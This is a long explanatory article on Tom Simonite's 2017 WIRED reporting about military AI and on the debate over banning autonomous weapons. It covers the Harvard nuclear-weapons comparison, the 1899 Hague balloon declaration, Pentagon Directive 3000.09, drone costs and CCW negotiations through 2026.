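# Tom Simonite's reporting on military AI and the debate over banning autonomous weapons

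## Autonomous weapons and the call for a ban before July 2017

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist and editor who covered artificial intelligence for WIRED. He has degrees in natural sciences from Cambridge and science communication from Imperial College London. He worked for New Scientist and ran the San Francisco bureau of MIT Technology Review before joining WIRED as a senior writer in June 2017. Roush (2022), in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*, reported his move to editing the magazine's business stories. The Washington Post then hired him as its Tech Companies Editor, according to Roush (2024), in *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*. An undated speaker biography, 1619 Education's *Tom Simonite*, says he edits technology coverage for the Post from San Francisco. His own reporting for WIRED therefore dates mainly from June 2017 to July 2022. The articles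 he commissioned and shaped as an editor are other people's work.

In his first summer at the magazine, Simonite wrote two articles about AI and war. In July 2017 he reported on a Harvard study that ranked AI with nuclear weapons as a military technology, and in August he argued that an outright ban on autonomous weapons was probably a waste of time. Both articles make claims specific enough to check against the nine years since. They appeared just before governments opened formal talks on such weapons, and a few months after the Pentagon began Project Maven, its programme for applying machine learning to drone video. By then the argument over a ban was almost five years old, and much of it was based on a misunderstanding of American policy.

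### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners and headline writers call such weapons "killer robots". A weapon that only steers itself, such as a cruise missile that finds its own way to a building, is not autonomous in this sense, because a person chose the target.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, watches the video, chooses a target and releases the missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can work this way, since a sailor would be too slow to approve each burst. With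 a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an example. The Harpy, which its manufacturer openly calls an autonomous weapon, circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares any radar signal it picks up with an onboard library of enemy radars, and dives on a match.

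The Harpy and the Navy's gun are decades old. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, neither the gun nor the Army's Patriot air-defence system contains AI in the modern sense, though both can engage targets on their own once activated. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without modern AI. Machine learning widens what a weapon can recognise, from a radar pulse to a truck or a face, which is why autonomous weapons became a new worry in the 2010s.

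Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile locks on after launch, with no one guiding it, yet the Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones a person chose. In 2023 the Pentagon specified that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a chosen target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends out a weapon to hit any tank of a given type has therefore left the selection to the machine. These definitions are American, and no agreed international one exists, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so two governments can both say they oppose autonomous weapons and mean different things.

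### The campaign and the 2015 letter

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and in April 2013 it and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and the campaigners doubted that software could do either. They argued that it would be hard to hold the commander or the programmer responsible if a machine killed unlawfully. They also had a moral objection, which would apply even if the machines worked perfectly. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* describes the movement's central aim as "meaningful human control", which it explains as preserving the human decision to kill, a decision that ought to be hard and take an emotional toll.

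AI researchers joined the call for a ban in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed it. The letter had no formal addressee, unlike the August 2017 letter from company founders, which was addressed to the United Nations.

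The 2015 letter argued that autonomous weapons were years away, not decades, and would proliferate. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or costly materials, so once one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, prices would fall, and the weapons would reach black markets, terrorists and dictators. The letter also compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and said AI researchers did not want others to tarnish their field by using it to kill.

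The researchers asked for a narrower ban than the campaign did. According to The Cipher Brief, the campaign sought a "comprehensive, pre-emptive prohibition" that would stop states from developing, making or using any fully autonomous weapon, while the researchers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" appears to exempt the Navy's gun and the Patriot, which shoot down incoming threats. It is much less clear whether it exempts the Harpy, which attacks air defences. The letter left these terms undefined, as the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) observes. That made it easier to sign but would have made it harder to turn into a treaty. According to the same article, more than 60 non-governmental organisations supported a treaty ban by 2017, but few countries had renounced the weapons and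 most major military powers had not ruled them out.

### The convention in Geneva

Governments took up the question under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The main text contains only general provisions. Separate protocols set the rules for specific kinds of weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

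This design lets the parties add a weapon without reopening the whole treaty. Any party may propose a protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN convenes a conference to negotiate one. In practice the parties first give the subject to a group of experts, which meets for a week or two at a time and reports back. A finished protocol comes into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Campaigners' favorite precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely.

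A ban is hard to reach through the CCW because its parties decide matters of substance by consensus, not by vote. The chair asks whether any delegation objects, and one objection is enough to stop a decision. This applies both to a draft protocol and to the mandate that allows experts to start negotiating one, so a state that dislikes where a discussion is heading can prevent it from becoming a negotiation. Consensus is attractive because a protocol adopted this way has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers, whose weapons matter most, but it also gives each of them a veto. When the CCW's parties could not agree to ban landmines in the 1990s, a group of states wrote their own treaty outside it, without the United States, Russia or China.

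In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and that November the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting on the subject the next spring. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, which supports a ban, reports that the third such meeting ended in April 2016 with a recommendation to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. It complains that the CCW had set no definite goal, although many delegations had endorsed human control. The parties approved the group in December 2016. It was due to meet in August 2017, but the UN cancelled the session because several states had not paid their dues, and Human Rights Watch (2017) called for "stronger and swifter action" instead of "dithering". When Simonite's two articles appeared, after three years of talks, the formal talks had been approved but had not begun.

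### Directive 3000.09

Before those talks began, the United States had become the first country to adopt a written policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is dated 21 November 2012 and was signed by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense. Its central sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the text does not require the judgment to be made at the moment of firing. A commander who studies an area, decides that only enemy radars are likely to be transmitting there and launches a Harpy-like weapon has exercised judgment. The campaigners and the Pentagon disagree about whether that amounts to meaningful human control.

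The directive sorts weapons by how much scrutiny they need. In the 2012 text, three groups go through ordinary procurement: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets; and autonomous systems, such as jammers, that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Any other weapon needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, before formal development and again before the military fields it. They check five requirements the first time and six the second. These include realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, protection against tampering, and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive everything except the legal review if there is an urgent military need.

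So an autonomous weapon that seeks out and attacks people would face a demanding approval process, but the directive does not forbid it. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text. The Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017, two months before Simonite's first article on the subject, and left the sentence on human judgment unchanged.

Many people nevertheless took the directive for a prohibition. Human Rights Watch called it the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, a description that Lawfare counts among the early mistakes. In 2016 the article in IEEE Spectrum criticized "many accounts" for saying that the policy required a human in the loop. But the article made the opposite error, presenting the directive as an order to begin developing and using such weapons, when the text only sets conditions for them. The Harvard report of July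 2017 and both of Simonite's articles that summer also describe American policy as stricter than it was. This error affects the argument because a treaty requiring a person in every decision to kill would have changed little for the Pentagon if it had already bound itself to that rule, but it had kept the option of using weapons without one.

Greg Allen, who co-wrote the Harvard report, became one of the clearest critics of the misreading. In a 2022 commentary for CSIS, he quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy obliged him to have a human in the decision cycle. "He is simply wrong," Allen writes. He also corrects a four-star general who had made the same claim about lethal force against people. In Allen's view, the colonel's mistake had practical consequences, because an officer developing defences against drones believed that the rules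 forbade something they had expressly exempted from senior review.

The misreading came partly from the drafting of the 2012 text, which introduces the groups of weapons exempt from senior review with the words "may be used". They therefore read like a list of the only weapons allowed. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told Defense One (2023) that the new version was meant partly to clarify that these were exemptions from review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do".

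Someone who watched what the United States did, without reading its rules, might reasonably have concluded that it had banned autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to put one through. He takes this as proof of how high the bar was. It could equally mean that officers never proposed autonomous weapons because they thought they were forbidden, which is the kind of mistake his own article documents.

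The revision took effect on 25 January 2023. In a Department of Defense account, officials described it as "a clarification, not a major change". A line-by-line comparison by CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, confirms that the sentence on human judgment stayed the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changed some of the provisions around that sentence.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
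|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same wording |
| Military sign-off | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select people as targets | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against equipment only |
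| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

The change in the last row is smaller than it looks, because another part of the 2023 text separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Two other changes met requests from Allen. The new version includes a flow chart showing which weapons need senior review. It also requires a new review of a modified system that already has approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. Weapons built on machine learning need frequent retraining, so the paperwork for a new review after every update would have amounted to a ban.

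Human Rights Watch (2023) had a different complaint, that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify ambiguous wording in the original, including the phrase about human judgment. The criticism is fair on clarity, but the vagueness was useful to the government. The same phrase was the centrepiece of the American position at the UN, where a precise definition would have committed the government to a precise answer. The old misreading also persisted, and in January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) was still telling members of Congress that, "contrary to a number of news reports", American policy does not prohibit these weapons.

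In 2026 the president ordered another revision of the directive. A national security memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year afterwards, the first fixed schedule in the policy's history, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or left commanders less room to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Congress has begun to put parts of the policy into statute. It now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would also write "appropriate levels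 of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passes with that clause, a defence secretary could no longer drop the phrase by reissuing the directive.

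## July 2017: the comparison with nuclear weapons

WIRED published Simonite's "AI Could Revolutionize War as Much as Nukes" on 19 July 2017. The article covered *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had written for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Simonite highlighted drones as agile as birds, software that breaks into networks by itself and convincing fake video as technologies that would make the United States and its rivals more powerful. He opened with an 1899 treaty that failed to keep aircraft out of war, and Allen told him that some technologies are too powerful to resist. Near the end, Allen also told him that many countries able to build nuclear weapons had decided not to, which is in tension with his earlier remark.

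### Four earlier technologies

Because the military effects of AI lay mostly in the future, Allen and Chan based their advice on precedent. They examined four technologies that had already changed American national security: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. They profiled each one on its destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual-use potential (how far it serves both civilian and military purposes) and the difficulty of monitoring what other countries do with it. They then scored how well the US government had managed each one against three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk.

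These goals conflict. If a government keeps a technology secret to protect its lead, companies can't put it to peaceful use, but if it lets companies sell the technology freely, it helps its rivals. Allen and Chan concluded that governments have to both promote and restrain commercial activity. They also concluded that some arms races are unavoidable but that governments can manage them, and that safety needs formal goals and its own budget.

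They then rated AI on the same five points. They judged its destructive potential, dual-use potential and difficulty of monitoring to be high, and its cost and complexity to be varied but potentially low. They called this combination a possible "worst-case scenario". An atomic bomb can destroy a city, but building one takes enriched uranium or plutonium, large plants to make them and many specialists. Few states can afford all that, and inspectors know which buildings to visit. AI, on this profile, could do great harm without the expense and visible industry that have kept nuclear weapons rare.

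The profile is too simple, because "AI" covers things with very different costs. Software that recognises a truck in a video is cheap to copy, while the most capable systems need large numbers of advanced chips that only a few factories make. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) treat the chip supply as one of the few means by which governments might control military AI, and cite how the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips in 2020. They add that chip production could become more or less concentrated, and that more efficient software could reduce the need for large computers. The worst case therefore describes cheap, narrow AI on a small weapon better than it describes the most advanced systems.

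The choice of cases is also a weakness, because all four technologies turned out to be transformative and none was expected to transform war but then disappointed. A government can learn from the comparison how to handle a transformative technology, but not whether AI is one. To argue that it is, Allen and Chan relied on the speed of recent progress in machine learning and on scenarios of what it might lead to.

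### What "on a par" means

Allen and Chan's central claim was that future progress in AI could make it a transformative national security technology "on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers, and biotech". Each of those technologies had greatly changed the strategy, organisation, priorities and spending of the American national security community. The atomic bomb, for example, led the United States to adopt a strategy of deterrence, create an agency to control nuclear materials, and build fleets of bombers, missiles and submarines. Allen and Chan expected AI to bring changes at least as large, but they did not claim that it would have comparable explosive power.

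By that standard the headline is fair, even a little cautious, since "could" and "as much as" is weaker than "at least as much". But it misleads by keeping only one of the four comparisons, the one that is a weapon. A reader who sees "nukes" thinks of a mushroom cloud rather than a reorganised defence budget. Far fewer people would have clicked on "AI could change war as much as computers", though it would have been equally faithful to the report.

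Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, argued that AI was a different kind of thing from nuclear weapons. "Artificial intelligence is not a weapon," he wrote in a 2018 essay excerpted by The Living Library. He called it an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, whose effect on military power depends on what armed forces use it for. Allen soon joined Horowitz and two colleagues in making the same argument in CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device or a battleship.

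This was less of a reversal than it seems, because three of the four comparisons in the Harvard report (aircraft, computers and biotech) already fitted Horowitz's description of a broad technology with many uses. An enabler can also be as important as a weapon, since the combustion engine made the tank, the submarine and the bomber possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for Congress with the same title as the Harvard report, found that most analysts expected AI to have at least an evolutionary effect on war, while a few expected very little.

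The choice of analogy matters more for arms control. A nuclear weapon is a distinct object, so states can define it, count it and ban it by treaty. Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", because AI is a general-purpose technology with no agreed definition, and much of its military use is in scheduling maintenance and processing images. They say a ban on all military AI would be like states in the late nineteenth century pledging not to use any industrial technology in war. But states at that time did negotiate over particular industrial products, such as gas shells and exploding bullets, and sometimes kept their agreements. An autonomous weapon is also a particular product, so Horowitz's point defeats the case for banning all military AI but leaves open whether states could ban one kind of weapon that uses it.

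### The Hague declaration of 1899

Simonite opened with a treaty of this sort. He wrote that in 1899 the world's most powerful nations, fearing the destructive power of a new technology, signed a treaty at The Hague that "banned military use of aircraft". They let it expire five years later, he wrote, and aircraft later contributed to the slaughter of the First World War. Allen and Chan used the same episode as evidence that restraint gives way when a technology is useful enough.

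The text is much narrower than that. *Declaration (IV,1)*, in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database, forbids its parties, for five years, to drop or fire explosives and other projectiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". Armies could still use balloons to observe the enemy or direct artillery. The Wright brothers did not fly until December 1903, so aeroplanes could be covered only as one of the "other new methods". The declaration applied only in wars between its parties, and it ceased to apply in such a war if a non-party joined the fighting. Britain did not join the declaration. It ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles*.

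The delegates' motive was also different. Colonel Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, sets out the history in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). Captain Crozier, an American delegate, argued that nobody could steer a balloon or aim from one, so its explosives might fall on noncombatants without helping the attacker. He proposed the five-year limit because he expected the technology to improve. Historians disagree about whether he had wanted a permanent ban or had worked against one. Either way, the powers gave up a weapon they thought useless and could reconsider when the five years ended.

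Governments reconsidered the ban in 1907, at the second Hague conference. By then there were steerable airships, and aeroplanes were improving fast. France, the leading air power, opposed a renewal, and Germany had its own airships to protect. Britain had refused to join in 1899 but now supported an extension because it feared that aircraft would undo its naval advantage. Twenty-seven of the 44 states present signed a new declaration, meant to last until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all ratified the first declaration, but none of them appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's list of parties to the 1907 one. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the new declaration. It also stopped applying once a state that was not a party joined a war, so it restrained nobody in 1914.

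The conference did agree to France's proposal to add the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, which extended the rule to attacks from the air. The states that rejected a ban on the weapon therefore still limited its targets, but this did little to protect cities in the two world wars.

The Harvard report puts the number of military aircraft at 50 in 1910 and 700 in 1914. All of that growth came after the first declaration had expired and the main air powers had declined to sign the second, so no state had to break a promise to build those aircraft. The episode supports a more limited version of Allen's argument, that states will renounce a weapon they consider worthless but become reluctant once they begin to value it. Militaries already wanted AI in 2017, so 1907 is the closer parallel.

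The 1899 conference also banned bullets that expand in the body, and that rule still shapes what armies issue to their soldiers. Its ban on gas shells didn't cover gas released from canisters, and Germany used this gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that drafters rarely foresee how a new weapon will develop, so an early ban works better if it specifies the purpose it forbids rather than the technical details. They suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft might have had a better chance than rules about their use, which proved very hard to follow in combat. That suggestion is speculative, but it runs against the lesson Simonite's readers would have taken from the story.

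The 1907 declaration never formally ended, because the third conference never met. China and the United States are still parties, as the Lieber Institute article notes. Richard urges Washington to withdraw now that attack balloons are useful again. In December 2025, Ukrainian balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow.

### A million drones for one aircraft

Allen and Chan's main example of how AI could upset the military balance was cheap drones. They wrote that a military could buy a million drones, at about $1,000 each, for the price of a single high-end aircraft. A million such drones would cost $1 billion, so the comparison holds only for a very expensive aircraft such as the B-2 stealth bomber, which cost over $2 billion each including development. No fighter costs close to $1 billion. A modern one costs around $100 million, which would buy 100,000 drones.

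Prices have since moved in the direction Allen and Chan expected, at least in Ukraine. In March 2025 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. These are small craft that a pilot wearing a video headset steers into a target. American prices are much higher. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme planned to start in 2026 by buying 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each, and to reduce the price to about $2,300 in later rounds.

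| | Price per drone | Drones for $100 million | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard report, 2017 | $1,000 | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Ukrainian plan, 2025 | About $600 | About 170,000 | About $600 million |
| Pentagon plan, first round, 2026 | About $5,000 | 20,000 | $5 billion |
| Pentagon plan, later rounds | About $2,300 | About 43,000 | $2.3 billion |

At Ukrainian prices, a million drones cost slightly less than one of the US Air Force's new B-21 bombers, which the service has priced at about $700 million. Buying a million drones sounded extravagant in 2017, but it had become ordinary by 2025, and Ukraine planned to buy more than four million in one year.

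The comparison still makes the drone look more capable than it is. A first-person-view drone typically carries a kilogram or two of explosive for 10 or 20 kilometres and flies once, while a bomber can cross an ocean and return. In a February 2025 study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Small drones still matter because armies can afford to lose most of them. Watling and Reynolds credited them with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

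Cheap drones have occasionally destroyed high-end aircraft directly. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. The operation took more than a year to prepare, and a count of drones per dollar leaves out both that work and the pilots. Most of these drones need a person to fly them, so a million drones are not a million autonomous weapons. AI matters to Allen and Chan's calculation because software that takes over when jamming cuts the signal, or that lets one person direct many drones, would remove that limit.

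### Room for limits

Neither Simonite nor the two Harvard authors concluded that governments should simply let this happen. The eighth recommendation in the Harvard report is that the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department study which applications of AI the United States should seek to restrict by treaty. The recommendation is for only a study, not a negotiation, but it assumes that some restrictions would serve American interests. Simonite reported it prominently.

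Allen's remark about nuclear weapons supports the same idea. Only nine countries have them, though many more could, which shows that states can turn down a very powerful weapon. But nuclear restraint rests partly on inspections, and Allen and Chan had rated AI as hard to monitor. Scharre and Lamberth explain that a smart missile can look the same as a dumb one, and that a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors had left. They suggest regulating what outsiders can see instead. States worried about swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of trying to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Armies now buy small drones by the million, so they would give up far more under a ban on small armed drones than they would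 have in 2017.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, offered Simonite a different compromise. Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter, which the article wrongly describes as a letter to the Obama administration, but he conceded that one country's decision to field autonomous weapons might change other countries' minds. He thought it more realistic that countries would have the weapons and "abide by a strict treaty on their use". Generals would accept this more readily than a ban, since no country would have to give up its weapons. But the approach has a poor record. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers attacked without abolishing either, then abandoned the limits in wartime. A treaty on use depends on each side believing that the other will hold back during a war, when it has both the weapon and a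 reason to use it.

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, was more hopeful about diplomacy, provided that governments did not see AI as a race with a single winner. He warned that safety and ethics would suffer if they valued being first too highly. The Harvard report took a mixed position on this point. It listed American technological leadership among its three goals and recommended more government money for AI research and for ways to defeat enemy AI. On 20 July, the day after Simonite's article appeared, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

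## August 2017: the case that a ban is impractical

On 20 August 2017, a month after Simonite reported on the Harvard study, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published an open letter to the parties to the CCW. The signatories included Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who had helped organise the 2015 letter, released it in Melbourne. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts had been due to hold its first meeting the next day. Within two days, Simonite (2017) published *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, in which he objected to how newspapers had reported the letter and to the idea of a ban.

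### What the founders asked for

In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), the founders made modest requests and did not use the word "ban". They welcomed the new expert group, offered it technical advice and urged governments to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race". They warned that autonomous weapons would allow fighting faster than humans can comprehend, and that despots, terrorists and hackers could misuse them. They closed by imploring governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers.

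The Guardian and The Washington Post nevertheless reported a call for a ban in their headlines, which Simonite called misleading. The claim came from the press release, UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), which said the letter urged the UN to "ban their use internationally" and quoted Walsh, Stuart Russell and the first signatory, Ryan Gariepy, each backing a ban. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the release. The newspapers had therefore misreported the letter, though their headlines reflected its organisers' aims.

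Walsh's university replied that adding autonomous weapons to the CCW's list would "effectively" be a ban. That overstates what the convention does. Its protocols on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers forbid a weapon outright, but those on mines and incendiary weapons mostly limit where and how armies may use them. A protocol on autonomous weapons could follow either model.

### The argument, step by step

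Simonite accepted that states can ban weapons, citing the treaty against chemical weapons and the protocol against blinding lasers. Scientific American's editorial *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* called for a prohibition like those on chemical and biological weapons. But Simonite's two examples ban only certain uses of a technology. The laser protocol forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The chemical treaty forbids the use of toxic chemicals as weapons, but a water company can still buy chlorine. The United States, Russia and China all joined both treaties, which are good precedents for banning one use of autonomy in weapons but not for banning all of it.

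Simonite wrote that autonomous weapons are a much broader category with no clear boundary, and that armed forces have already begun to cross into it. His examples were the Harpy and Aegis, the US Navy's radar and missile system for defending ships, which can engage incoming aircraft and missiles without human intervention. This is a serious objection to a total ban, which would need a definition that separates the Harpy from an ordinary guided missile. Campaigners answer that they want to protect a human decision, whatever the machine. The ban advocate in IEEE Spectrum drew a "bright red line" at a machine's decision to kill, reasoning that most people would agree that there should be no killer robots. But human control is also hard to define, since a sailor who has two seconds to stop an automatic gun barely controls it.

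Greg Allen thought armed forces would find autonomous weapons too useful to resist. Callender (2017) made a similar case in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, saying that many AI experts think autonomous systems would often do better than humans in defensive roles. That argument is persuasive for shooting down missiles, but it gives no reason to let software hunt people. Allen's point has gained force as the weapons have spread. An earlier article against a ban, The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, described deployment as "far off". By August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

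Simonite also pointed out that the United States and Britain rejected a ban. Only 19 of the CCW's 123 parties had called for one, by UNSW's count. But states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the great powers. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and landmines became so stigmatized that the United States nearly stopped using them.

The stigma against landmines has weakened since then. The United States approved sending them to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning them because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty made without the great powers can still change what those powers do, but the members that border one are the most likely to leave.

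Simonite ended with Rebecca Crootof, a researcher at Yale Law School, who thought campaigners would do better to focus on regulation. For example, the law of war could be adapted to machines, and new rules could settle who is responsible when a program kills civilians. This is good advice if the only alternative is a total ban, but since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. This two-tier approach would forbid weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and the situations in which armies may use them, and it would require human supervision.

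### Four weapons under three rules

How much the unclear boundary between autonomous and other weapons matters depends on the rule. A rule might have to classify Aegis in its automatic mode, a Harpy, a homing missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular ship, and a small drone that searches a district for people and attacks those it finds.

| | Total ban | Ban on anti-personnel systems | Two-tier rule |
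|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, automatic mode | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
| Harpy | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within limits, if its effects are predictable |
| Homing missile aimed at one ship | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The total ban covers Aegis because its software selects targets once a sailor switches it to automatic. The Navy could keep the ships but would have to approve each shot, which might be too slow against a salvo of missiles. Few navies would sign a treaty that required this.

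A ban on anti-personnel systems would not cover Aegis, which shoots at missiles and aircraft, even though aircraft carry people. In 1988 the crew of an American Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The crew made that decision, but an automatic system could make the same mistake. Unlike an anti-personnel ban, the two-tier rule would cover such a case, because it could limit Aegis's automatic mode to short periods, in waters without civilian traffic, under a supervisor able to switch it off.

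The Harpy is the hardest case. The anti-personnel ban permits it because it attacks radars, even though it also kills whoever is operating them. Under a two-tier rule, its user would have to know roughly what it might hit. The user could plausibly know this for a one-hour flight over a known air-defence site, but much less plausibly for a nine-hour flight over a region where the enemy can move a radar next to a hospital.

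All three rules allow the homing missile only because the pilot chose the ship. If the pilot fires the same missile into a stretch of sea to find a ship by itself, it becomes an autonomous weapon. Likewise, if a drone pilot picks out a soldier and software completes the dive after jamming cuts the signal, a person has still selected the target. All three rules forbid a drone that selects its own human targets, and they differ only on Aegis and the Harpy, which armed forces already own. Simonite's objection about the blurred boundary therefore counts against a total ban but has little force against a ban on machines that find and attack people on their own.

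### From the first meeting to the 2026 report

The expert group finally met in November 2017. Two years later the CCW's parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At the review conference of December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, resisted. The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked them for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines.

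Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but cannot force states to negotiate. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. That autumn the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* shows that delegates were still citing that date two years later. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128).

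The experts adopted their report by consensus early on 5 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack sets the specific target and the timing, so it does not cover the homing missile aimed at one ship. The report says that states should limit such weapons' targets, duration and area, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

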